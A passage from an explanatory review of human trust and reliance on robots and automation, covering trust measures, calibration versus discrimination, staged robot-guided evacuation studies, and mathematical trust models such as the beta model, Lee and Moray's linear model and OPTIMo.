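- how much attention they paid to the task and the robot, judged from the direction of the head;
- how far the head moved from its starting position;
- how closely the speed of the hand matched the robot's;
- how long they took to start moving after the robot did.

The researchers added the smoothness and curvature of the robot's own path, and trained several machine-learning models to predict which motion each person preferred. The best model, which combined three others, was right 84.07% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

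That figure probably overstates how well the method would work for someone new. The 14 people made only 210 choices, so the researchers generated another 630 artificial examples and labelled each one according to the five real examples nearest to it. As they describe it, they did this before setting aside a fifth of the data for testing, so the test data could include artificial examples that closely resembled the training data. They also balanced the test data by answer rather than by person, so the same person's choices could appear in both the training and test data.

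The models also predict preferences, which Campagna and colleagues acknowledge do not measure absolute trust. Someone can prefer one of two motions and trust the robot very little in both cases.

The same movement also meant different things in different people. A preference for the new motion went with more attention to the task in one participant and less in another. Some earlier researchers took moving around as a sign of discomfort, while others found that people who lacked confidence in a robot froze until it had finished. In this experiment, people generally moved more with the motions they preferred.

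### Physiology

Physiological measures record bodily changes from moment to moment, and researchers infer trust from attention, stress or brain activity. Eye tracking has the clearest rationale, because people who trust a machine less tend to look at it more often. A driver who keeps glancing at the controls of her automated car may doubt it, or she may just find it interesting. The measure also needs a task in which looking at the machine is separate from the person's own work.

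Sweat and heart rate are less specific signs of trust. Electrodes on the hand can detect sweat because it makes the skin more conductive, but people sweat from pleasure and mental effort as well as from fear. People should be calmer during a stressful task if they trust their partner, and in one driving study, those who trusted their automated car were expected to show a smaller jump in heart rate during a crash. But heart rate was only part of that study's combined measure of trust, and attempts to use variation in heart rate to measure trust in automation have had little success. Kohn and colleagues advise against using sweat or heart rate as a main measure.

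Brain recordings can detect a person's surprise at a machine's error before the person acts. But she may be surprised because she trusted the machine, and may still trust it afterwards, so surprise isn't necessarily a sign of distrust. Hormones are just as hard to interpret, as the rise in oxytocin in the Pepper experiment showed. Kohn and colleagues recommend brain measures mainly to people who study how trust works, and eye tracking as a supplement to behavioural measures.

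### Why 5 out of 7 is not 71%

None of these measures directly shows whether trust is too high or too low. Suppose the nurse averages 5 out of 7 on Jian's scale, and the robot completes 80% of its lift rides. These figures don't show that she undertrusts the robot, because her score is not an estimate of how often it succeeds. That is still true if the score is converted to a percentage, whether 71% (5 divided by 7) or 67% (the position of 5 on a scale that starts at 1). One nurse's 5 may be another's 6, and the step from 4 to 5 need not equal the step from 5 to 6. The average also includes answers about security, integrity and familiarity, which a success rate does not cover.

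To compare a person's trust with a robot's reliability fairly, researchers need to measure both as the same quantity, such as a success rate. A researcher can ask the nurse how many of the next 100 lift rides the robot will complete. If she says 85 and the robot's actual success rate is 80%, her estimate is 5 points too high. If she also says 85 for corridor trips, where the robot succeeds 98% of the time, that estimate is 13 points too low. Her average error is only −4 points because the two errors partly cancel, but the average size of her errors is 9 points. Researchers should therefore score each condition separately and ignore the sign when they average the errors.

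Schaefer's scale already uses percentages, so some of its items allow this kind of comparison, but its total does not because it averages many different qualities.

Most studies of calibration use cruder scores. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 papers and found three main methods of measuring calibration.

The most common test is whether people rate a more reliable system higher than a less reliable one. People can pass this test and still overtrust both systems, or undertrust both.

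Other studies correlate trust with reliability across several levels, which has a similar weakness. If someone rates systems that are 50%, 60% and 70% reliable as 70%, 80% and 90% reliable, their ratings correlate perfectly with actual reliability, but each is 20 points too high.

In 18 papers, researchers compared people's behaviour with an ideal. One experiment asked people to find dangerous vehicles in a set of images and let them delegate images to an automated aid. Given the aid's reliability and the rewards for speed and accuracy, the researchers could work out that delegating 18 images was too many and 10 too few. This method measures appropriate reliance well if the ideal is right, but a person may delegate too much because she is tired, even if she knows exactly how reliable the aid is.

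### Calibration without discrimination

A person can rely on a robot as often as it is right overall and still be no better at accepting its right answers than its wrong ones. Suppose a robot reads the labels on 100 samples and proposes a ward for each, and 80 of its proposals are right. The nurse accepts 64 of the 80 right proposals and 16 of the 20 wrong ones, which is 80% of each.

| | Robot right | Robot wrong | Total |
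|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse accepts | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Nurse rejects | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

She accepts 80% of the proposals, which equals the robot's reliability, so a study that compared only those two numbers would call her perfectly calibrated. Discrimination is the ability to rely on the robot more when it is right than when it is wrong. A simple score for it is the difference between the two acceptance rates:

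64/80 − 16/20 = 0.80 − 0.80 = 0.

She is no better than chance at telling right proposals from wrong ones. Of the proposals she accepts, 80% are right, and so are 80% of those she rejects.

A second nurse also accepts 80 proposals, but 76 of them are right and 4 are wrong, so her score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75.

The values used earlier for the delivery robot (10 for a success, 5 for doing the job by hand, and a loss of 5 for clean linen or 40 for a routine sample) show what this difference is worth. Over 100 cases, the totals are:

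| | Clean linen | Routine samples |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 700 | 0 |
| Reject everything | 500 | 500 |
| First nurse | 660 | 100 |
| Second nurse | 840 | 700 |

Matching her acceptance rate to the robot's reliability doesn't help the first nurse. She would do better to accept every proposal when mistakes do little harm and reject every proposal when they do serious harm. The second nurse does better than both fixed rules because she rejects most of the wrong proposals.

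If the nurses also state how likely each proposal is to be right, one number can reflect both calibration and discrimination. The Brier score, which forecasters use, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right proposal as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better:

- If the first nurse says 80% every time, she scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.
- If she says 60% every time, she scores 0.20. The extra 0.04 is the penalty for poor calibration, (0.8 − 0.6)².
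- If the second nurse says 95% for the proposals she accepts and 20% for those she rejects, she scores 0.07. Both figures are correct for their groups, so she is as well calibrated as the first nurse, and the improvement of 0.09 comes entirely from discrimination.

Discrimination is harder to measure than overall acceptance because it depends on how people respond to errors, and a good robot makes few. With only 20 wrong proposals, an observed acceptance rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%. A robot that is right 98% of the time makes only about two errors in 100 trials, so researchers would need to run far more trials or introduce errors on purpose.

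## When trust and reliance match actual reliability

Researchers can test two common assumptions by setting how often a machine is right in an experiment. There is weak evidence for the assumption that people who trust a machine more also use it more. The assumption that trust and use both follow the machine's reliability is closer to the truth, but people often underuse very reliable machines and sometimes follow a robot that has just failed in front of them.

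### Do people who trust more rely more?

In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and reliance. The average correlation between the two across people was low, so someone who trusts a machine more does not necessarily rely on it more.

In her dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) had reviewed the same question. She looked for papers that had both a trust questionnaire and a direct record of what people did. She left out those that reported only people's accuracy, because a person can be right without following the machine. She found 14 papers on trust and reliance in general, four that also varied workload and six that varied the machine's reliability.

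The general papers contained 25 correlations between trust and use, ranging from −0.23 to 0.71. They averaged 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in how much people used the machine. Weighted by number of participants, the average is about 0.17. The highest correlation came from only six people, and the same paper reported another of −0.16. In the largest study, with 360 people, the correlation was 0.30 when the automation did less of the work and 0.09 when it did more.

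The true link could be somewhat weaker or stronger than this. One paper reported a significant correlation but left out a non-significant one, which raises the average. But questionnaires are imprecise, and people who use the same machine may differ little in their trust. Both of these lower correlations.

A low correlation between trust and use across people also leaves open whether trust affects what each person does. Suppose one nurse rates her trust in the delivery robot 6 out of 7 and another rates hers 5, but both send the same kinds of samples with it. If the robot starts to fail, both may lower their ratings and use it less. Each nurse's trust and use would then fall together, even though the difference between the two nurses' ratings did not predict a difference in use.

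People's self-confidence explains some of the gap. In Patton's experiment with a simulated warehouse, people used the automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in their own ability. People can misjudge this comparison because they often overrate their own skill at difficult tasks.

How much people rely on automation also depends on the task. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US Army aviators did four simulated flying tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation, which was 70% reliable in some trials and 90% in others. Neither their general inclination to trust technology nor their score on Jian's scale after each trial predicted how much they used the automation. Over 68 trials, they chose to hand over resource management 59 times and target tracking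 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24. When their workload was high, they were also more likely to follow an on-screen prompt to switch the automation on.

The aviators used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability. Each trial lasted only five minutes, which may have been too short for them to notice the difference. The sample of 17 people was also too small to rule out a modest link between trust and use. Their scores rose by about one point for every 10% increase in use.

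How often people look at a machine may follow their trust more closely. Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and visual checking, meaning people who trusted a machine more tended to look at it less. That figure comes from two studies, of 35 and six people. In *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three further experiments and found the same pattern for trust in the machine's performance, but no clear link between checking and trust in its process or purpose.

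### What happens when a machine becomes more reliable

Trust and use both rise with reliability. The papers in Patton's review that varied reliability all found this, although few reported enough figures for her to calculate how closely trust and use were correlated. Patton and Wickens later found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance.

"Twice as fast" is only a rough comparison, because a questionnaire score and an acceptance rate have no common unit. But it does give designers a reason not to read too much into ratings, since an improved robot may be rated much higher while nurses use it only a little more.

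*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports two experiments in which 208 and 163 participants used snow forecasts to decide whether to close a school. Closing was the right decision if at least 6 inches fell. The forecasts led to the right decision either 70% or 90% of the time, and some participants also saw the raw data behind the forecasts.

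This way of counting errors ignores those that don't affect whether the school should close. If the forecast is 3 inches and 5 fall, the school should stay open either way. If the forecast is 4 inches and 6 fall, the error is again 2 inches, but the school should have closed. A forecaster and a head teacher could therefore correctly give different figures for the same system's reliability.

People trusted the forecasts at both levels of reliability. The more reliable forecasts led to more trust, more use and more accurate decisions, though participants still tended to underuse them.

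### Why people with an aid can score below the aid

Short and Patton both cite a series of experiments in which people working with an automated aid scored no better than the aid would have scored alone, and often worse. The shortfall was largest when the aid was very reliable. People with the aid still usually scored higher than people without one.

For example, suppose a nurse checks a robot's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. She rejects 10% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Because each question has only two possible answers, she gets the right one whenever she rejects a wrong one.

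| Robot's right answers | Right answers she rejects | Wrong answers she rejects | Her final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 7 | 12 | 75 |
| 80 | 8 | 8 | 80 |
| 90 | 9 | 4 | 85 |
| 98 | 9.8 | 0.8 | 89 |

Her skill is the same in every row, but she improves on the worst robot's results and worsens those of the two best. As the robot becomes more reliable, she has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to reject by mistake. Overruling it helps only if more than half of the answers she rejects are wrong, and with her rates that happens only while the robot is less than 80% reliable.

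The arithmetic treats all errors as equally costly. Where they are, she should need stronger grounds to overrule a better robot.

Matching her acceptance rate to the robot's reliability would not by itself help, as the sample labels example showed. Patton reports that people sometimes match their use to a machine's reliability, but more often they underestimate it and use the machine even less.

### Why false alarms and misses have different effects

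Many automated aids give a signal only when they detect a problem, so people must decide how to respond to both alarms and silence. Researchers call acting on an alarm *compliance* and taking no action when the aid is silent *reliance*. Since "reliance" has a broader meaning here, *reliance on silence* is a clearer term for the second.

Two aids can be equally reliable overall but deserve very different treatment. For example, two delivery robots that should call for help only when stuck might each make 100 difficult trips and get stuck on 40. The first calls on all 40, but also on 20 others when nothing is wrong. The second calls on only 20 of the 40 and never gives a false alarm. Each is right on 80 of its 100 trips.

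| | When it calls for help | When it is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with false alarms | Stuck 40 times out of 60 (67%) | Fine 40 times out of 40 (100%) |
| Robot with misses | Stuck 20 times out of 20 (100%) | Fine 60 times out of 80 (75%) |

A nurse who understood this would go at once when the second robot called and check on it occasionally when it was quiet. She could leave the first robot unchecked when it was quiet, and might finish what she was doing before answering its call.

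People's behaviour broadly follows this logic. *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006), a simulated drone study, describes earlier evidence that false alarms make people comply less with alarms, while misses make them rely less on the aid's silence. In other work that Patton cites, people whose aid often missed problems glanced more at the task when no alarm sounded. Those who got many false alarms responded to alarms slowly or not at all.

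Misses and false alarms have not always had equally strong effects, perhaps because a false alarm interrupts people while a miss can pass unnoticed. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* by making both errors equally noticeable. Their 68 participants monitored drones using a collision-avoidance aid that tended either to miss dangers or to give false alarms.

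Both kinds of error lowered trust by similar amounts, but they affected behaviour differently. People complied more with alarms from the aid that missed dangers, and relied more on silence from the aid that gave false alarms. A trust score would therefore not have shown what people had learned, and a single figure for overall use could have missed it too. Researchers need to measure responses to alarms and to silence separately.

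Two papers Patton reviewed differ on how workload affects trust and reliance. In one, people under a heavier load trusted an aid more and complied with it more, but they relied on its silence most when the load was light. In the other, a heavier load changed neither trust nor reliance, although people looked at the automated task less.

### The staged evacuation

People use very good decision aids too little, but in the best-known experiment on trust in robots, participants relied on a robot too much. The experiment grew out of research on robots that could guide people out of burning buildings.

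Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, recruited 106 people for one online experiment and 129 for another, and asked them to find the exit of a virtual maze in two rounds. Before each round, people chose whether to have a robot guide them. A good robot went straight to the exit within 30 seconds. A bad one took 90 seconds, or stopped in a corner with no exit.

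Self-reported trust fell by 53% after poor guidance. Its correlation with the decision to use the robot was 0.745, far above Patton's average of 0.15. The maze was likely to produce a strong correlation because some people had a good robot and others a bad one, which spread out both trust and use. The researchers also asked people whether they had trusted the robot when they decided whether to follow it, so some may have given an answer that fitted their choice.

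*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) describes how the researchers then staged an emergency in a real building. They did not tell the volunteers, mostly college students, what the experiment was about. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, each volunteer followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher was steering the robot.

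The main experiment had 26 participants. The robot led 13 of them to the room efficiently, but with the other 13 it first entered the wrong room and drove in circles. Artificial smoke then set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, they saw the robot pointing towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot rather than leaving the way they had come in, which was marked with exit signs.

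The researchers then tried more serious failures with small groups. In some cases the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. The robot pointed six people to a dark room blocked by furniture. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) reports that 37 of all 42 volunteers followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Since everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, 11 of the other 16 volunteers must have done so too.

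### Did people trust the robot too much?

The result is weaker evidence of overtrust than it first appears. Half of the people in the main experiment had seen the robot work well and had no particular reason to doubt it. The other half had seen it get lost but eventually reach the right room, and the exit it pointed to in the emergency was real. With only 13 people in that half, the true share who would follow such a robot could be as low as about 75%. Only six people saw the dark room, which is the clearest case of overtrust.

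People may also have followed the robot without thinking much about its abilities. The researchers suggest that it became an authority figure under time pressure. Wagner, in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, adds that few participants noticed the exit sign because they were looking at the robot. Participants who had not seen another way out were not really choosing the robot over the door.

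The participants also gave the emergency low scores for realism. If they suspected that the smoke was part of the experiment, they had little to lose by going where the robot pointed. They said they trusted the robot, but they said this after following it.

It is also unclear why people abandoned faulty robots in the online maze but followed one in the building. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger makes people more willing to hand responsibility to a robot. That is possible, but the low realism scores count against it, and the two experiments differed in other ways. In the maze, people could decline the robot's help before they set off, and they had seen it fail at the same task. In the building, they had seen the robot fail to find a meeting room, which revealed little about whether it could find the emergency exits.

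### Later evacuation experiments

Later tests confirm that people often follow a robot in a staged emergency. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot-guided evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning, and a robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% of the 112 participants followed it. The sample is much larger than in the 2016 study, but the 95% figure combines participants from different conditions and does not show whether people would be less likely to follow a robot that had already made a mistake.

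*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated a physical evacuation experiment in virtual reality, using methods registered in advance. People's choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot closely matched those in the physical experiment, so virtual reality seems a reasonable substitute for a staged emergency. Neither method can show how people would behave in a real fire. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) notes that participants in physical evacuations also know they are in an experiment.

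Other people can easily influence evacuees more than a robot does. In a simulation described in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), most people followed a crowd running towards a different exit instead of following the robot. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, cites another team's experiment in which only about 12% of evacuees followed a robot. In a virtual experiment, he also found that more people followed a robot that led them all the way than a series of robots that each pointed to the next.

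Outside evacuations, people sometimes ignore robots. In *Red or blue door* (2024), 75 people searched a virtual maze with a drone that advised them which way to go, but too few took its advice for the researchers to carry out their planned analysis. People therefore have no general tendency to obey robots. A robot has more influence when it is the most obvious source of guidance and people have to decide quickly.

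### When reliability changes during use

A robot's reliability can change. The delivery robot may do well at night and badly at visiting time, when the lift is crowded. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had people operate a robot through difficult scenarios. The robot's autonomous mode became less reliable for a while, at different points in different runs.

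The drops changed people's trust, how often and when they switched the robot's autonomy on or off, and how they rated their own performance. The researchers compared a range of possible influences and found that trust was more closely tied to people's own actions than to the robot's performance. A person may be unable to tell whether she or the robot caused a bad run, which makes it hard to judge the robot correctly.

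The timing of errors also affects trust. *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* used a simulated farm vehicle with an imperfect collision-avoidance system. The more recent the system's errors were, the less reliable people thought it was and the less they trusted it. It makes sense to give recent errors extra weight if a machine's reliability may have changed, but if it has not, two errors close together can lead people to underestimate a reliable robot.

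A bad early experience can also have a lasting effect on trust. Short cites a 2024 study by Rittenberg and colleagues in which people trusted an unreliable system less than they should have, even as it improved. So even after the hospital fixes its robot's trouble with the lift, nurses may not use the robot to send samples again for some time.

Computer simulations can explore such changes quickly, but they are not evidence about people. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026), the simulated team with an unreliable robot had the highest trust score of any scenario, 73.2, although it completed only 33.4% of its tasks. In experiments with people, trust usually falls as reliability falls, so this result may reflect the model's rules more than human behaviour. The model matched published effects within their margins of error for only four of eight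 factors.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Some overtrust is easier to see when people do not know they are being tested. Wagner describes an experiment by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students, who had recently received a security warning, to let it into a secure building. When the robot had an excuse, 80% opened the door. In interviews afterwards, 15 said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway.

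We can hardly say these students trusted the robot completely, since they thought of a serious risk and took it anyway, perhaps because it seemed very unlikely or because refusing felt awkward. The experiment is clearer evidence of unsafe reliance than of excessive trust.

In cars, overtrust often starts when drivers misunderstand what the system is for. *The Development of Overtrust* describes drivers who believed that a partly automated car could drive itself and took their hands off the wheel in conditions it was not designed for. Such a driver may be right that the car steers well on a motorway, but she mistakenly expects the same elsewhere. A nurse makes the same mistake when she sends a robot into the lift with a sample because it does well in corridors.

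*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses Tesla as a case study of the same problem. It links drivers' excessive reliance to their knowledge of the technology, their experience with it, and their confidence in the system and in themselves. Cases like these show that overtrust happens on real roads, but not how common it is, because drivers who watch the road and take over in time are rarely investigated. To estimate that, researchers would also need to know how drivers outside these cases behave.

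People can expect too much of a machine before they have used it. Wagner also reports a survey in which 55% of parents of children with a mobility disorder expected their child to climb, jump or run while wearing a robotic exoskeleton. The children were nine years old on average.

### What helps trust and reliance match reliability

People can adjust to a machine's errors only if they notice them. Robinette and colleagues found this when testing ways for the robot in the maze to fail. When it searched everywhere except where the exit was, some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. When it got stuck against a wall, people did not understand that anything was wrong. Trust fell sharply after the researchers switched to failures that people could recognise. These were pilot tests and did not compare visible and hidden failures under controlled conditions. The drone experiment adds some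 support, since misses lowered trust as much as false alarms did once people could notice both equally well.

The case for quick and clear feedback is mostly inference, because none of these experiments compared people who learned the outcome at once with people who learned it later. But a nurse who never hears whether her samples arrived cannot learn how reliable the robot is. Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir likewise argue that trust and reliance are less closely related when people cannot tell how much a machine is helping them.

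Repeated use gives people more evidence of the robot's reliability, but more slowly than they might expect. If the robot completes 98% of its corridor trips, a nurse who watches ten of them has an 82% chance of seeing no failure. She would have to watch about 35 to have an even chance of seeing a failure. In the lift, where the robot completes 80% of its rides, she has an 11% chance of seeing ten successes in a row. A few trips are usually enough to identify an unreliable robot, but not to tell a good one from an excellent one.

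Studies that Patton cites suggest that familiarity with an automated driving system can increase trust and lead to better use of it. Familiarity can also do harm, because after a long run of successes people may stop checking the system and respond too slowly when it fails. The benefit of practice therefore probably depends on whether people experience some failures during it.

Stable performance should make it easier to match trust and reliance to reliability, because what people learned about a machine earlier still applies. Experiments have shown that changes in reliability alter trust and use, and that trust can lag behind an improvement. There is no such evidence that people judge a stable machine accurately, and the forecast users relied too little on a good one.

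The staged evacuation showed that seeing a machine fail is not enough by itself to make people's reliance match its reliability. People had made only one trip with the robot, and they could not judge its exit until they reached it.

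## Mathematical models that estimate a person's trust

Vinanzi and colleagues reviewed 101 mathematical models that let a robot reason about trust. All of them appeared between 2013 and 2023, and each had some kind of experimental test. The review sorts them by method:

| Type | Models | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 54 | A formula always gives the same trust value for the same inputs |
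| Probabilistic | 28 | The model holds probabilities for different levels of trust and updates them |
| Machine-learned | 8 | A program learns from examples how to predict trust |
| Game-theoretic | 2 | The model works out trust from what each party stands to gain or lose |
| Mixed | 9 | The model combines several of these methods |

Simple formulas are the most common models. Of the 57 papers that used a deterministic method, alone or with another type of method, 35 estimated trust by adding up weighted factors such as the robot's success rate and speed.

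The review also separates the models by who trusts whom. *Artificial trust* is a robot's trust in a person or another robot, such as the delivery robot's estimate of whether a porter will load it correctly. The review uses *natural trust* to mean a robot's estimate of how much someone else trusts it, such as whether the nurse expects it to deliver her sample. Of the 101 models, 51 cover only natural trust, 40 only artificial trust and 10 both.

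A robot can base its trust in a porter on how well he works, as happens in nearly half of the models in which robots assess people. But it has to infer a nurse's trust in it from evidence such as its own successes and failures and how often she takes over. With a good estimate of her trust, the robot could warn her before she sent a sample into the lift.

### Counting successes and failures

One simple probabilistic model treats trust as an estimate of the robot's success rate. It uses a beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two counts, *α* for successes and *β* for failures. The average of the curve is the trust estimate:

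trust = *α*/(*α* + *β*).

If the nurse knows nothing about the robot, both counts start at 1. The curve is then flat, so every success rate is equally plausible, and the estimate is 0.5. After 8 successes and 2 failures, *α* is 9 and *β* is 3, so the estimate is 9/12 = 0.75. If each failure counts as three, *β* is 7 and the estimate is 9/16, or about 0.56.

A failure can change the trust estimate more than a success does, even when the model gives both equal weight. If the estimate is 9/12 (0.75), another success raises it to 10/13 (0.77), while a failure lowers it to 9/13 (0.69), a change three times as large.

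Each new outcome also changes the estimate less as experience accumulates. After 80 successes and 20 failures, the estimate is 0.794, and one more failure lowers it only to 0.786.

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, fit this model to individuals. Each person has four numbers of her own: the two starting counts, a weight *s* for each success and a weight *f* for each failure. If the robot's reliability stays at *r*, her trust eventually settles at

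*rs*/(*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

This equals *r* only if the two weights are the same. If a nurse counts each failure three times, her trust will settle at 0.94 for the corridor, where the robot completes 98% of its trips, and at 0.57 for the lift, where it completes 80%. More experience will not bring these values closer to the robot's actual success rates.

If we read her trust as a probability, giving failures extra weight can lead to bad decisions. A robot that is 95% reliable is worth using for a routine sample, where the threshold is 0.9, but her estimate would settle at 0.86 and she would carry the sample herself. She may give failures extra weight because they do more harm, but the threshold already accounts for that harm, so she would be counting it twice.

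A weakness of the model is that it uses only the totals, so two failures last month and two this morning lead to the same estimate. In the farm-vehicle experiment, however, people trusted an aid less when its errors were recent. The model would also be slow to respond if the hospital repaired the lift, because the old failures would still count in full.

### A linear model

An older approach gives recent events more weight. John Lee and Neville Moray proposed it in 1992, and *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018) describes its three ingredients: earlier trust, the robot's performance, and faults. A simplified version is

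new trust = *a* × old trust + *b* × performance − *c* × fault.

Suppose *a* is 0.8, *b* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.1. After a success, performance is 1 and fault is 0; after a failure, performance is 0 and fault is 1. If the nurse's trust is 0.75, a success raises it to 0.8 and a failure lowers it to 0.5. The influence of each event shrinks by a fifth with every later trip, so about a tenth of it remains after ten trips.

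This model can follow a change in reliability quickly, but its estimate of trust never settles. At the same level of trust, a failure on the thousandth trip has the same immediate effect as one on the first. The formula can also produce impossible values. If trust is at 0.1, a failure lowers it to −0.02, which the program has to raise to zero.

### OPTIMo

Both of these models can run on the robot's record alone. *OPTIMo*, which Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek published in 2015, also uses the person's behaviour. Its full name is the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model. It applies to teams in which a robot works by itself and a human supervisor occasionally takes over. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) lists its four inputs:

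- whether the robot performed well (0 or 1);
- whether the person intervened (0 or 1);
- whether she reported that her trust had fallen, stayed the same or risen (−1, 0 or +1);
- her own rating of her trust, from 0 to 1.

OPTIMo is a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of probability rules that link a hidden quantity, here a person's trust, from one moment to the next. At each step, it predicts how the robot's latest performance has changed that trust, then corrects the prediction using what the person did or said.

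A small example with invented numbers shows how the correction works. After a poor trip, the robot gives a 20% probability to low trust, 50% to medium and 30% to high. It also assumes that the nurse would take over 60% of the time if her trust were low, 30% if it were medium and 10% if it were high. She takes over. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the chance of what she did and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

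| Trust | Before | Chance of a takeover | Product | After a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The takeover doubles the probability that her trust is low, but does not prove that it is. If she had let the robot carry on, that probability would have fallen to 0.11. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the assumed probabilities of a takeover. People also take over for reasons unrelated to trust, and some do so more readily than others, which is why OPTIMo fits its parameters to each person.

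Xu (2016) reports in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* that the model predicted trust more accurately than several earlier techniques and could update its estimate in real time. He then built robots that behaved more conservatively when a supervisor's estimated trust fell, in order to restore good teamwork. Xu tested this with a simulated drone and a full-sized autonomous vehicle, and found that it improved efficiency.

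### How the three models compare

Guo and Yang compared the three models on data from 39 people. Each person had steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the images the drones sent back. The drones also flagged possible threats, and were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

For each person, the beta model learned typical parameter values from the other 38 and adjusted them to her first ten ratings. It then predicted the rest, with a new rating from her every tenth trial. The errors are on a scale from 0 to 1:

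| Model | Average prediction error |
|---|---|
| Beta | 0.072 |
| Lee and Moray's linear model | 0.101 |
| OPTIMo | 0.139 |

The beta model did best of the three, but Guo and Yang tested OPTIMo without its inputs about people's behaviour, which are the main reason to use it. They removed these inputs to give all three models the same information.

The beta model also depended on people rating their trust regularly. Its error was 0.059 with a new rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25 trials. Most people's trust settled as the experiment went on, so repeating their last rating might have predicted the next few well. Guo and Yang did not compare their model with this simpler method.

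The model did not suit everyone. Guo and Yang found three groups:

- "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the robot's record and then settled;
- "oscillators", whose trust kept swinging;
- "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low throughout.

Four people almost always reported very low trust. A robot would probably not win such people's trust through a run of successes.

### Choosing actions with trust in mind

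An estimate of trust is useful only if the robot can act on it. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built trust into the robot's planning in *Planning with trust for human-robot collaboration*, and later extended the work in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*. They used a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices by a decision-maker who cannot see everything that matters.

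In their experiments, a robot arm and a person cleared three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The model has five parts:

- *State:* which objects are still on the table, which the robot can see, and the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7, which it cannot.
- *Actions:* the robot chooses which object to reach for next.
- *Observations:* the person either lets the robot continue or picks up the object herself.
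- *Trust update:* new trust is *m* × old trust + *k*, plus some random variation. The values of *m* and *k* depend on the object and on whether the robot succeeded, failed or gave way to the person.
- *Rewards:* the team gains or loses points according to what happens to each object.

The robot keeps a probability for each level of trust and revises these probabilities after every move. A planning program then finds the action with the best expected total reward, taking into account how each action affects later trust. Sometimes the best action earns slightly less reward now but lets the robot learn about the person's trust or change it.

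The model also has to predict when people will step in. If a person thinks the robot will succeed with probability *q*, the expected reward from letting it continue is

*v* = *q* × (reward for success) + (1 − *q*) × (reward for failure).

Taking over always earns 0. The model sets the chance that she lets the robot continue at 1/(1 + *e*^(−*v*)), which is 50% when *v* is 0 and rises with *v*. Higher trust affects her choice by raising *q*. The formula gives these chances for two values of *q*:

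| Object | Reward for success | Reward for failure | Lets it continue if *q* = 0.6 | Lets it continue if *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 65% | 71% |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 40% | 80% |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 14% | 86% |

Whether people let the robot handle the glass depends heavily on how much they trust it. A robot that can handle every object should therefore start with the bottles, which people will probably let it handle with little regard to trust, and leave the glass until it has earned some trust.

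### What the table-clearing trials showed

Chen and colleagues fitted the model to the answers of 222 people who watched videos of the robot online. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed, and it fell more if it had been high before the failure.

The evidence that trust improved the predictions of people's behaviour is weak. The model with trust fitted slightly better than one without it (a log-likelihood of −153.37 against −156.40, where higher is better), but it had at least three more parameters. The Akaike criterion, a standard correction for complexity, subtracts one point from the log-likelihood for each parameter, which cancels almost all of the gain.

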